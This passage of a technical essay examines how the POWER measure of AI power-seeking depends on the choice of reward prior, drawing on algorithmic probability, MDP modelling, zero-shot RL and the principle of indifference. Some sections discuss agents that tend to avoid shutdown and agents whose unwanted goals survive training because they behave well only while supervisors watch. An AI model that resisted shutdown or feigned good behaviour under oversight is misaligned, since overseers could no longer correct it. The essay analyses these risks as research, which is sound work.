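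In prediction, data can make up for a poor choice of machine. Neth contrasts a "natural" machine, on which a sequence of zeros is simple, with a "gruesome" one, on which ten zeros followed by ones is simpler. After ten zeros, predictions based on the two machines differ. Predictions based on different machines almost surely converge as more of the sequence comes in. The calculation of POWER uses no such data. It averages over goals that the agent might have, before anyone has observed what the agent does, so the bias from the choice of machine remains in the result.

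Sterkenburg also explains that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights of a mixture directly, as long as the weights are computable. Someone who already knew which goals deserved more weight could construct a machine to match, but they couldn't learn which goals those are from an appeal to simplicity.

### Looking for a natural machine

Many of the machines in these examples look contrived. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to rule out such machines using mathematics alone. On an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, a string of a million random bits has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Another machine, U_bad, prints that string when its input is 0, and otherwise drops an initial 1 and behaves like U_nice. The string's probability on U_bad is more than 1/2.

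Müller noticed that U_bad can imitate U_nice with one bit, while U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general the ones that are hard to imitate.

To test this, Müller studied a random walk over all universal machines. After a machine reads one random bit, it processes the rest of its input exactly as some machine would, possibly a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. For example, U_bad becomes U_nice after reading a 1. If the walk eventually spent a stable share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights, and averaging over the machines with them would remove the need to choose one.

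Müller proved that the walk has no stationary distribution. There is an infinite chain of universal machines in which the first leads to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. A walk that enters the chain has at least a 28.87% chance of following it forever.

The walk does converge for some smaller collections of machines. But if every machine in such a collection applies the same computable permutation to its outputs, the walk also converges for the new collection, and the probabilities are the same except that the strings are renamed. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity. The argument is convincing for methods that treat all renamings alike, as purely mathematical ones tend to do, but it leaves open whether facts about a particular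 agent could favour one machine.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that the choice of universal machine matters even more for decisions than for predictions. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a simplicity prior over environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. They showed that a suitable universal machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, including doing nothing.

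Their machine assigns a high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so. Because it never deviates, it never learns that deviating would not end its rewards. More of the same data would not help, but extra exploration can, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also points out.

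This trap does not carry over directly to POWER, because AIXI's prior is over environments, whereas POWER assumes a known environment and averages over goals. A second result, about Legg–Hutter intelligence, is closer to POWER. This measure scores a policy by its average reward across computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Leike and Hutter proved that with one choice of machine, AIXI scores close to zero while some other policy scores close to 1. With another choice, doing nothing comes arbitrarily close to the top score. Both POWER and Legg–Hutter intelligence average over a prior before any data arrive, so data cannot correct the bias introduced by the choice of machine.

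One remedy would be to allow only machines that can imitate some standard reference machine with a short program, and that the reference machine can imitate with an equally short program. This would exclude U_bad, but not all bad machines. With ε at 1/1000, the machine that makes AIXI stick to a policy needs 10 bits to imitate the reference machine. The number of bits the reference machine needs to imitate that machine depends mostly on the description lengths of the reference machine and the policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. Leike and Hutter add that the remedy only moves the problem, because someone still has to choose the reference machine.

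### The labels that programs read

Agreeing on a machine would not determine a reward prior, because programs work on labels and someone still has to decide which label stands for which state. Neth mentions this choice of labels as a separate source of dependence on language but sets it aside, since the choice of machine already causes enough problems for prediction.

Suppose the machine is fixed, and consider only three programs of equal length. They return the first, second or third bit of a state's label as its reward. Each program has probability 1/3. Here are two ways of labelling the five terminal states:

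| | First labelling | Second labelling |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 100 | 100 |
| a2 | 010 | 010 |
| a3 | 001 | 000 |
| b1 | 000 | 001 |
| b2 | 110 | 110 |
| POWER of L | 1 | 2/3 |
| POWER of R | 2/3 | 1 |

The second labelling swaps only the labels of a3 and b1. The programs are identical, but the third now describes a different goal, and the ranking reverses.

Müller's renaming argument also applies here. To measure the complexity of a gas, for example, we have to write the state of its particles as a string, which could list either the positions or the velocities first. Each convention is a computable permutation of the other. A change of labels can therefore have the same effect as a change of machine. The two changes can also cancel out, since the prior would describe the same goals as before if the machine translated the new labels back into the old ones before running any program.

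Realistic labels raise the same issue on a larger scale. If the label of a Pac-Man screen includes the number of dots eaten, a program can reward eating dots by reading that number. If the label is a grid of pixels, the program first has to recognise dots, so it may be longer than a program that rewards the brightness of one corner of the screen. Designers would be much more likely to choose the reward for dots, so a simplicity prior over pixel programs would predict their goals poorly.

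Labels can also contain a record of the agent's past actions, as with Ofer's action logger. Turner doubted that a simplicity prior would make goals independent of this record, because many simple reward functions depend on it. For example, a function that gives a reward of 1 if the agent took a certain action at a certain time, and 0 otherwise, has a short program whichever action and time we pick. Turner therefore expected that when goals can depend on every past action, a simplicity prior would change the numbers but not produce a general tendency to keep options open.

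## Priors taken from the agent's interface, learned features or training

Every prior so far depends on someone's choice of states, features or labels. That choice might instead come from facts about the agent. Sensors limit which situations an agent can tell apart, a neural network can learn its own features, and training makes some goals more likely than others.

### States determined by sensors and actions

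In Pac-Man, far-sighted agents with randomly drawn goals mostly avoid dying, because death leads to a single game-over state. But someone could describe death by the red ghost as "5 googolplex" different states that happen to look alike. Dying would then seem to offer far more options than surviving. Turner once took such examples to show that results about power depend on subjective modelling, but argued the opposite in a 2021 post, *MDPs are not subjective*:

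1. A trained policy receives observations and outputs actions. Its builders choose an encoding for each, such as game screens for the observations and numbered commands for the actions.
2. The world then determines which observations can follow each action.
3. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, the observations are the states of an MDP. Nobody has to choose a separate list.
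4. "The ghost is 5 googolplex states" is therefore a factual claim about the encoding. It implies that a reward function could treat that many versions of death differently.

The claim is false for Pac-Man, because an observation would need about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits to distinguish so many versions, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Turner accepts that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

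Step 3 fails for agents that see only part of their surroundings, because their next observation also depends on things they can't see. Turner thinks the same point holds for these agents but doesn't explain how. One could treat the agent's whole history as its state, but that brings back the problem of Ofer's action log.

The researcher Adam Shimi objected, in a comment on the LessWrong version of *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, that the post had only moved the subjectivity to the choice of interface. An encoding of Pac-Man could have just three states: the start, the ghost and living happily ever after. Under that encoding, avoiding the ghost would no longer count as seeking power.

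Changing the camera has the same effect in the three-and-two example. Suppose a1, a2 and a3 are rooms that look identical through a robot's camera. If the states are camera images, L has one exit and R has two, so with independent uniform rewards L scores 1/2 and R scores 2/3. A sharper camera that shows the room numbers raises L's score to 3/4, although the robot can't go anywhere new. The new camera does let the robot's builders write goals that depend on the room number, though they may not want to.

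Shimi expected the problem to be manageable in practice. Designers want enough states for the agent to perform well, which rules out the three-state Pac-Man, and a model simple enough to use, which rules out Ofer's log. Shimi thought that the same actions would probably count as power-seeking under most acceptable models between these extremes. The two cameras are a small counterexample, since a robot could reasonably be equipped with either.

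Turner replied that the encoding doesn't have to be unique. To forecast what future agents will do, we can consider the encodings that people might give them, choose a reward prior for each, and see what the theory predicts. In the camera example, let q be the probability that the robot has the sharper camera. For a far-sighted robot, the probability that moving to L is optimal is

q · 3/5 + (1−q) · 1/3

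which is above 1/2 when q is above 5/8. We can average POWER in the same way if rewards have a common scale across the two models. L then has the higher average only if q is above 2/3.

This procedure replaces a modelling choice with an empirical question about which agents people will build. But the reward prior must still be chosen separately for each encoding. For the same camera images, it could draw an independent reward for every image, draw weights on colours, or be a distribution over short programs. Turner's argument specifies the list of states for a particular agent, but not how likely the agent is to have each goal.

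### Auxiliary goals from a learned encoder

One way to get goals for an agent that sees only images is to learn features from the images and draw rewards from those. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, did this to discourage agents from causing unwanted damage. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals:

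R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no action)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then pursuing auxiliary goal i optimally, and λ scales the penalty. The penalty, like POWER, depends on optimal values for goals the agent may not have. But a gain for one goal can't cancel a loss for another, as it could if the penalty were on changes in POWER.

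An earlier version of AUP used small grids with dozens of states and drew auxiliary reward functions uniformly at random. This was impractical in SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, because learning to pursue random rewards there would have taken far too much experience. Turner and colleagues let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder on the screens it saw. This is a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct the image. In the main experiments it produced a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent trained for a million steps to pursue this reward, and usually for another 3.9 million on its actual task with the penalty.

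In further experiments, the encoder produced up to 64 numbers, and the researchers drew a weight between 0 and 1 for each. This is a feature prior with positive weights, but the signs of learned features can be arbitrary. An autoencoder can usually reconstruct images equally well if the sign of one of its numbers is flipped throughout. Retraining it could therefore reverse an auxiliary goal.

The tasks rewarded agents for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Side effects were changes to patterns of green cells, which the task reward ignored. The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

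| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easier levels | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells, more green cells present | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The side-effect score compared the final green cells with those that would have existed if the agent had not interfered. The score depends on more than the final screen, so a reward function over single screens can't exactly express the goal of avoiding side effects, even though the penalty helped to achieve it.

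Turner and colleagues were surprised that one auxiliary goal was enough. They suspected that optimal values are strongly correlated across goals in SafeLife, because destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve. If so, POWER in this game may be less sensitive to the reward prior than in the three-and-two example. The choice of auxiliary goal still mattered, though. On all four tasks, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken screen reduced side effects less than the encoder did. On the task with random yellow cells, it removed 48% of PPO's side effects, while the encoder removed 61%.

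Four or eight auxiliary goals gave surprisingly poor results, although adding goals had helped in the small grids. Rewards from encoders with more outputs were also harder to learn. The experiments therefore don't separate how well a set of goals represents what people care about from how easily an agent can learn to pursue those goals.

### How the expected tasks determine the features

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, agents train in an environment before they are given a task. Research on this problem deals more directly with which features an agent should learn. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the problem so that the distribution of test tasks is unknown during training.

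A common approach uses successor features, which are predictions of how much of each feature a policy will encounter in future. When a reward function r arrives, the agent finds the weighted sum of its features that fits r best. With C again standing for the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ, here over the states in the training data, the weights are

z = C⁻¹ · (average of r(s)φ(s) over the same states)

and the agent then acts as if the reward were z·φ(s). With perfect learning, it behaves optimally for every reward function that is a weighted sum of its features. For any other reward function, it has lost some information.

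This loss makes the task prior important. Ollivier proved that acting as if the reward were z·φ(s) is the best use of z under the white noise prior, in which rewards are independent and normal, but not under every prior. Researchers who use successor features without choosing a prior therefore implicitly assume the white noise prior.

Suppose an agent can go directly to any of five terminal states, which are equally common in its training data. It has only one feature, so z is a single number, and it chooses the state with the highest expected reward given z under the prior. The table gives its average reward for two possible features under two priors. One prior draws independent standard normal rewards, and the other puts a reward of 1 at a random terminal state and 0 elsewhere.

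| Feature values at the five states | Independent normal rewards | One random goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, −1 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| No feature needed: the agent knows every reward | 1.16 | 1 |

Ollivier shows that when rewards are normally distributed and the agent can go straight to any state, it is best to compare two states and go to the better one. This holds even if neighbouring states have similar rewards, and the prior only affects which two states to compare. When there is instead one random goal, the agent does better with a feature that has a different value at every state, because z then identifies the goal.

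The bottom row gives the usual POWER of a state with these five exits. The other rows resemble the variant that Turner and colleagues sketched for agents with limited learning ability, because they average what an agent with one feature actually achieves. This variant uses the reward prior both to take the average and to decide which features the agent should have learned.

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) finds much more agreement between priors when agents must stay close to a reference policy, such as the one that collected their training data. Under this constraint, tasks with independent normal rewards, a single random goal, or rewards scattered over several random states all lead to the same best features, at least approximately.

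The three priors agree because an agent that can change its behaviour only slightly gains an amount that depends on the squares and products of rewards. The averages of these are the same under all three priors, apart from an overall scale and a constant reward that favours no action. When an agent can optimise fully, its gain also depends on other properties of the prior, which is why scattered and normal rewards with the same covariance gave different POWER scores earlier.

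The best features still depend on the training data, because all three priors use the reference policy's distribution of states and actions. Random goals, for example, come from places this policy visits. The best features also depend on the discount rate γ. In a deterministic environment, a far-sighted agent needs features that record broad differences between distant regions, while an agent with γ close to 0 needs features that distinguish the actions available in its current state.

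Later work has improved these methods without removing the dependence. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that practise on tasks drawn from a prior over z. On a set of simulated control tasks, one such method reached about 80% of the performance of leading algorithms trained on each task separately. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, learned features by predicting how a compressed description of the state will change, adding a term to keep the features diverse. Their method matched or beat more complex ones and still worked when the data covered little of the environment. But they note that such agents are near-optimal only for rewards within the span of their features. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), performance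 also depends heavily on which states the data cover and how each task distributes its rewards.

A feature prior uses features to decide which goals are likely. Zero-shot learning methods choose which features to learn based on assumptions about likely goals, so a reward prior built on those features inherits the assumptions. Some methods, such as next-state prediction, do not specify a distribution over tasks, but their training objective and data still determine which differences between states the features preserve.

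### Goals compatible with training

Training gives more direct evidence about an agent's goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind use this evidence to narrow the set of possible goals. They call a goal training-compatible if the trained agent's behaviour in the states it visited during training is optimal for that goal. They assume the agent learns one of these goals, chosen uniformly at random.

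One example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both compatible with this training. When researchers later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar apply the permutation argument to an agent in a new situation that can either shut down or continue. Suppose shutdown is optimal for some training-compatible goal, and the agent could keep returning to any of n unvisited states. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of these states makes continuing optimal. The swap changes only rewards that played no part in training, so the new goal is also training-compatible. Therefore, at most one in n+1 training-compatible goals favours shutdown. With nine such states, at least 90% of these goals favour continuing or are indifferent.

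The proof assumes a finite environment, non-negative rewards, a far-sighted agent, and a new situation from which the agent can't reach any state seen in training. It also counts the shutdown reward only once, whereas the agent can collect other rewards repeatedly. Suppose there is one alternative state, where the agent can stay forever, and both rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100 times that state's reward, so shutdown is optimal for only 1 goal in 200. If shutdown gave its reward at every step, as terminal states do in the three-and-two example, it would be optimal for half of all goals.

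The uniform draw is harder to defend, because it treats the rewards of new states as unrelated to anything the agent learned. Suppose an agent learned in a separate room to choose a blue square over a red one. It then faces the three-and-two example, where L has three red exits and R has one blue exit and one green exit. If each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the training gives no information about the new exits, so L still ranks above R.

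If goals are instead independent uniform weights on colours, only those that weight blue above red are compatible with the training. Moving to L is never optimal for these goals, whereas before training it was optimal with probability 1/3. The POWER of L falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and that of R rises from 2/3 to 3/4. The agent's goal is compatible with the same training in both cases, but what the agent learned carries over only under the colour prior.

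The CoinRun results suggest that real agents carry over what they learn to new situations. The agent ran to the end of new levels, which it would have had no particular reason to do if its goal had separate random rewards for all the unseen states. Its behaviour makes more sense if it had learned a goal like "reach the end", which depends on a feature that old and new levels share. A uniform draw over all compatible reward functions gives such goals almost no weight.

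Krakovna and Kramar don't assume that the learned goal matches the training reward, and cite Turner's 2022 argument that reward is not the optimization target. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led the agent to receive it. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish may strengthen its tendency to recognise rubbish and move towards it, without giving the robot a desire for reward or a ranking of all possible rooms. Critics reply that some systems, including language models, do learn to pursue reward. Even if they are right, this results from how those systems learned and doesn't follow from the definition of a reward function.

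A prior over the rewards that designers might write is thus different from a prior over the goals that agents end up with. Turner's earlier example of a video game designer is good evidence about the kinds of reward people choose. To infer an agent's goals from those rewards, we would also need to know how a particular training process turns rewards into behaviour, and whether that behaviour is coherent enough to describe as pursuing a goal.

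Training might also select goals in a way that favours power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with broad, unwanted goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce those goals. If so, a uniform draw would give them too little weight. But other goals, including the ones designers want, could produce the same behaviour and receive the same reinforcement. The argument explains how unwanted goals could survive training, but we would still need to know how often agents develop them.

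### Estimating goals from behaviour

Instead of relying on such arguments, one could estimate how common each goal is by training many agents and testing their choices. But tests can only distinguish goals that lead to different choices in the situations tested. In CoinRun, moving the coin separates agents that pursue the coin from those that try to reach the end of the level. If the end is always on the right, though, this test can't separate agents that try to reach the end from those that try to move right.

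The testers must also decide how to describe the options. Suppose they offer 100 agents one red, one blue and one green room, and 40 choose red. If they record colours, they may predict that these 40 agents would go to L in the three-and-two example, where all the exits are red. If they record room numbers, they have learned about only one red room. For a language model, the options might be outcomes described in words, and the estimates would then apply to those descriptions.

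Complete knowledge of the agents' preferences would not be enough to determine their POWER, because preferences do not fix the scale of each agent's utilities. Two research groups could therefore agree about every choice they observed and still calculate different POWER scores.

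## Whether a reward prior can be fixed without a representation

We can infer little about an agent's goals from its sensors, learned features and training until we decide how to describe its options. A general rule could make the choice of representation irrelevant if it assigned a reward prior to any description of an environment and always assigned equivalent priors to equivalent descriptions. But if the rule also treats all states alike, it can only return priors over goals that give the same reward everywhere.

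### What the rule would have to do

The rule takes a list of states and their transitions, and returns a probability distribution over reward functions on those states. If two lists describe the same environment, the rule should assign the same goals the same probabilities under both.

Two kinds of redescription matter here. Renaming gives the states new labels, and each state should keep its reward. Splitting replaces a state with several copies that differ only in a detail that is supposed not to matter, such as the serial number on a door. A goal carried over to the longer list of states doesn't depend on this detail, so all copies of a state have the same reward.

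The rule should also treat all listed states alike, which means that permuting the states leaves the prior unchanged. The independent-state prior has this property.

### Splitting one state

Start with a list of two states, a and b, and split b into the copies b1 and b2.

1. Because b1 and b2 are copies, R(b1) = R(b2) with probability 1.
2. Equal treatment means that exchanging a and b2 leaves the prior unchanged. So R(b1) = R(a) with probability 1.
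3. All three rewards are therefore equal. Merging the copies again gives R(a) = R(b) on the original list.

The same steps work for a list of any length. Every reward function is then a constant c. An agent earns c at every step whatever it does, so every action is optimal and every state has the same POWER, the average of c.

A more modest rule would treat states alike only when the transitions don't distinguish them, but this doesn't always avoid the problem. Suppose an agent has two buttons, which lead to terminal states a and b. If splitting b gives the agent a separate button for each copy, it has three buttons leading to three terminal states, and nothing in the transitions distinguishes a from the copies. The proof then works as before. It fails if the agent still has two buttons and chance determines which copy of b it reaches, because the agent can then reach a with certainty but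 not either copy.

### Whether copies must have the same reward

A defender of the independent-state prior can reject step 1 because a longer list permits finer goals. For example, someone might care about the serial number on a door. In that case the two lists are not equivalent, and b1 and b2 can have different rewards.

The independent-state prior does pass a weaker test, which is that adding states to the list never changes the joint distribution of the other states' rewards. The rewards of a and b1 are therefore related on the longer list exactly as those of a and b were on the shorter one. But POWER still changes. With uniform rewards, it is 2/3 for the agent with two buttons and 3/4 for the agent with three.

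We could also drop the requirement that copies have the same reward, and ask only that splitting a state never changes a POWER ranking. This leads to the same result. Let state S have a single exit, a, and state T a single exit, b. Equal treatment makes their POWER equal. Now split b, and let an agent at T choose between b1 and b2. S and T remain tied only if

E[max(R(b1), R(b2))] = E[R(a)] = E[R(b1)]

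where the second equality follows from equal treatment. The larger of the two rewards is never below R(b1), so the averages can agree only if R(b2) never exceeds R(b1), except with probability zero. By the same reasoning R(b1) never exceeds R(b2). The copies have equal rewards after all, and steps 2 and 3 follow.

Anyone who lets copies have different rewards must therefore accept that splitting a state can change the ranking, and must decide which splits give the agent a real new option. Most people would count two rooms with different contents as two options, but two rooms that differ only in their serial numbers as one. We can't tell these cases apart from the transitions, because T has two exits in both.

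Another approach is to merge equivalent states into as few groups as possible, then treat those groups equally. One natural test allows a grouping if each action takes all members of a group to the same groups with the same probabilities. A single group containing every state always passes this test, because every action leads from that group back to itself, so the merging ends with only one state. To stop it earlier, someone has to specify which states look different or matter differently.

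A rule could also favour some states over others because of their labels. A simplicity prior does this, but its weights depend on the choice of universal machine.

### Equal probabilities for unequal lists

The splitting proof is a version of an old problem in probability theory. John Maynard Keynes named the "principle of indifference", under which alternatives are equally probable if we know no reason to favour one over another. Terrence Fine objected in 1973 that if we are ignorant about a set of alternatives, we are also ignorant about their subdivisions and combinations, and applying the principle to these gives different probabilities.

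Fine's objection applies directly to POWER. Suppose we know only that an agent wants to reach exactly one of the five terminal states in the three-and-two example. The POWER of a state is then the probability that the agent can reach its goal from there. If the five goals are equally probable, L has a POWER of 3/5 and R has 2/5. If we split b1 and b2 into two versions each, there are seven equally probable goals, so L has 3/7 and R has 4/7.

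Quantities raise a similar difficulty, which the mathematician Joseph Bertrand made famous in 1889. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2 if side lengths are uniformly distributed, 1/4 if face areas are, and 1/8 if volumes are.

A uniform distribution of rewards involves the same choice. One could instead make the square or the cube of each reward uniform between 0 and 1. This never changes the order of L and R under independent rewards, but it can change other comparisons. Take state W, whose only exit leads to L. If the j-th power of each reward is uniform, the best of n rewards averages nj/(nj + 1). W has more POWER than R when γ is above 2/3 if the rewards themselves are uniform, above 7/10 if their squares are, and above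 5/7 if their cubes are. At γ = 0.69, W therefore has more POWER than R only if the rewards themselves are uniform.

### Carnap's two measures

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to base probabilities on the structure of a formal language. A state description specifies, for every individual, which properties it has. A structure description records only how many individuals have each combination of properties. Carnap considered two measures. The measure m† gives every state description the same probability. The measure m* gives every structure description the same probability and divides it equally among the state descriptions that fit it. With two individuals and one property, the results are:

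| Which individuals have the property | m† | m* |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Only the first | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Only the second | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/3 |

m† and m* are both possible reward priors if the individuals are terminal states and the property is having a reward of 1 instead of 0. Under m†, a separate coin flip determines each reward. Under m*, we first choose how many states to reward, with every number equally likely, and then choose which ones. With five terminal states, L has a POWER of 7/8 and R has 3/4 under m†, compared with 3/4 and 2/3 under m*. L has more POWER than R under both priors, as the permutation theorem requires for priors that treat all states alike, but the values depend on the prior.

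Branden Fitelson explains in *Inductive Logic* that under m†, finding the property in one individual never makes it more likely in another. Under m*, it raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3 in the example above. So m* lets us learn from one individual about another, but its values depend on the vocabulary. If the language contains a second property, the same observation raises the probability only to 3/5, even though we have learned nothing about the second property.

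Adding individuals causes less trouble. Carnap remarked that m* gives a sentence the same probability in every finite language that contains it, as long as the number of one-place predicates is fixed. But Rubin and Suppes found counterexamples in languages with two-place predicates, which describe relations between pairs of individuals.

Carnap rejected the unrestricted principle of indifference because it leads to contradictions, according to *Inductive Logic*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him. He required equal treatment of individuals only within a chosen language, and only when nothing already known distinguishes them. His last system added parameters for the range that an attribute covers and for how similar two attributes are. A feature map supplies the same kind of information about states.

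In physics, experiments can show which alternatives to count. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. Treating the four arrangements of labelled particles as equally likely gives Maxwell–Boltzmann statistics, which match m†. Counting only how many particles are in each state gives three equally likely cases and Bose–Einstein statistics, which match m*. Photons follow Bose–Einstein statistics, electrons follow Fermi–Dirac statistics, and no known particles follow Maxwell–Boltzmann statistics exactly. Physicists could not have deduced this from the principle of indifference. For reward priors, the corresponding evidence would be about the goals agents actually have.

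### What survives every redescription

Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* proves that these problems are not limited to one method. One of its examples uses the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution compatible with what we know. If we know nothing about an object and our language has only the word "colourful", the object is colourful with probability 1/2. If the language instead has separate words for red, blue and green, and "colourful" means at least one of these, the probability is 7/8.

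In their framework, a redescription translates every event into an event in another language and preserves "or" and "not". It is faithful if one event implies another exactly when the first's translation implies the second's. A faithful redescription therefore neither adds nor loses information. A method is representation-independent if it gives matching conclusions under all faithful redescriptions.

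Halpern and Koller proved that if we know only which possibilities remain open, a representation-independent method can at most rule out probabilities of 0 and 1 for an uncertain event.

They illustrate the reasoning with colours. Suppose a method gives "colourful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. "Red" is a faithful translation of "colourful", so it must also have probability α, and so must "blue" and "green". If no object has more than one of these colours, "red, blue or green" has probability 3α. But this phrase is also a faithful translation of "colourful", so its probability must be α, which is impossible because α is greater than 0.

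For reward priors, the relevant events are claims about an agent's goal, such as "moving to L is optimal", which is true for some goals and false for others. If we know only which goals are possible, a representation-independent method cannot narrow the probability of such a claim beyond the range from 0 to 1.

The theorem also covers methods that return a range of probabilities. A rule for reward priors must choose a single distribution, and Halpern and Koller credit Jeff Paris with a simpler impossibility proof for that case, published in 1994.

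Their theorem does not cover cases where we already know something about probabilities. They construct a representation-independent method that takes the premise that an event's probability is at least 1/4 and yields the conclusion that this probability is at least 1/3. They do not consider such methods very interesting. They also prove that no representation-independent method can treat unrelated matters as independent by default. The independent-state prior makes this kind of assumption about rewards.

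One response is that a choice of language carries information about the world, so our conclusions should depend on it. Halpern and Koller partly agree, but they argue that it would be strange for two agents that have not yet observed anything to disagree about the distance to a tree just because their sensors differ, or to change their minds after swapping sensors.

Rewards are somewhat different, because changing a robot's camera before training can change which goals it learns. But replacing the camera after training need not change its goals. If we then draw a new independent reward for every image that the new camera can distinguish, we change the robot's POWER for no good reason.

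### Jaynes's appeal to symmetry

The physicist Edwin Jaynes offered the best hope of saving the principle of indifference. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he argued that we should apply it to whole problems instead of events. If a problem has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on anything the problem leaves unspecified.

Jaynes applied this idea to another of Bertrand's puzzles, which is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/3 if the angle at which it meets the circle is uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle.

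The puzzle does not specify the circle's size or position, so Jaynes required the answer to be the same for a slightly smaller or shifted circle. Together with rotational symmetry, the size requirement means that the probability density of chord midpoints per unit area must be proportional to r^(q−2), where r is the midpoint's distance from the centre and q is some positive number. This excludes the distribution that gives 1/3 but allows those that give 1/2 (q = 1) and 1/4 (q = 2). The position requirement then leaves only q = 1. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a circle on the floor, and the 128 that landed across it fitted the predicted distribution well.

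Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, replied that the same symmetries of rotation, size and position can produce all three of Bertrand's answers. They give a unique answer only after the procedure for selecting the chord is specified. Jaynes imagined long straws falling without regard to the circle, so that when the circle moves, the same straw crosses it along a different chord. With other selection procedures, the same symmetry leads to different equations. Drory also describes an experiment that supports a different answer from Jaynes's.

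Jaynes's argument is also hard to apply to goals because it attributes the experimental result to the thrower's lack of skill. Nobody can aim straws precisely enough to favour one circle over another slightly to its left, and Jaynes makes a similar point about well-shuffled cards. Designers, however, choose reward functions with particular outcomes in mind, so we can't expect the goals they choose to be spread evenly over all states.

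Jaynes also recognised that a problem can have too many symmetries for any distribution to satisfy them all. In one classic puzzle, we know that a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and we have to find the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. Jaynes suggested that this puzzle has too many symmetries because it leaves so much unspecified. The splitting proof shows that reward priors face the same difficulty if we require equal treatment and also allow any state to be split.

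### Symmetries of the dynamics

A weaker requirement would use only the symmetries of the environment's dynamics. A symmetry is a permutation of the states that preserves all the transitions once we relabel the actions to match. If two people number the states differently but write down the same transitions, they face the same problem in Jaynes's sense. A reward prior based only on the dynamics should therefore stay the same under all these permutations.

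The three-and-two example has 12 such symmetries, because there are six ways to rearrange the a-states and two ways to arrange the b-states. None of them exchanges L with R, since L has three exits and R has two, and none exchanges an a-state with a b-state. All of the following priors respect the 12 symmetries:

| Prior | POWER of L | POWER of R |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform rewards | 3/4 | 2/3 |
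| Independent uniform weights on colours | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Reward 1 at every a-state, 0 at every b-state | 1 | 0 |
| Reward 0 at every a-state, 1 at every b-state | 0 | 1 |

The colour prior respects every symmetry because all the a-states are red, while b1 and b2 have different colours whose weights come from the same distribution. It ranks R above L, and the independent-state prior ranks L above R, so the dynamics do not determine the order. The dynamics do not limit the scores either, because for any x and y between 0 and 1, a prior that always gives reward x at the a-states and y at the b-states respects every symmetry and gives L a POWER of x and R a POWER of y.

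Turner and colleagues also appeal to "environmental symmetries", but in a different sense. They swap L and R in their proof to pair up different priors, and do not require any prior to stay the same under the swap. The swap does not preserve the transitions, because a3 would have to become an exit of R.

The difference matters for the ten variants of the colour prior. Only the original, in which all the a-states share a reward, favours R. It is also the only variant that stays the same when we rearrange the a-states, and so the only one that respects the dynamics. An equal mixture of all ten variants also respects the dynamics, but it favours L. We therefore can't use symmetry to choose between the mixture and the original.

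Even complete symmetry doesn't determine a state's POWER. Suppose a state has five terminal exits, so any permutation of the exits preserves the dynamics. The state's POWER is 5/6 if the exits' rewards are independent and uniform, 1/2 if all the exits share one uniform reward, and 1 if exactly one exit, chosen at random, has a reward of 1.

Choosing the symmetric prior with the highest entropy doesn't help either, because we have to decide which variables to measure the entropy over. Measuring it over the rewards of individual states leads to the independent uniform prior, while measuring it over colour weights leads to the colour prior.

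### Priors for a limited set of redescriptions

A more achievable aim is to specify which redescriptions should make no difference. One chooses a list of states or features, picks a prior for it, and translates that prior into every permitted description. Equal treatment is then required only for the original list, so the splitting proof does not rule this approach out.

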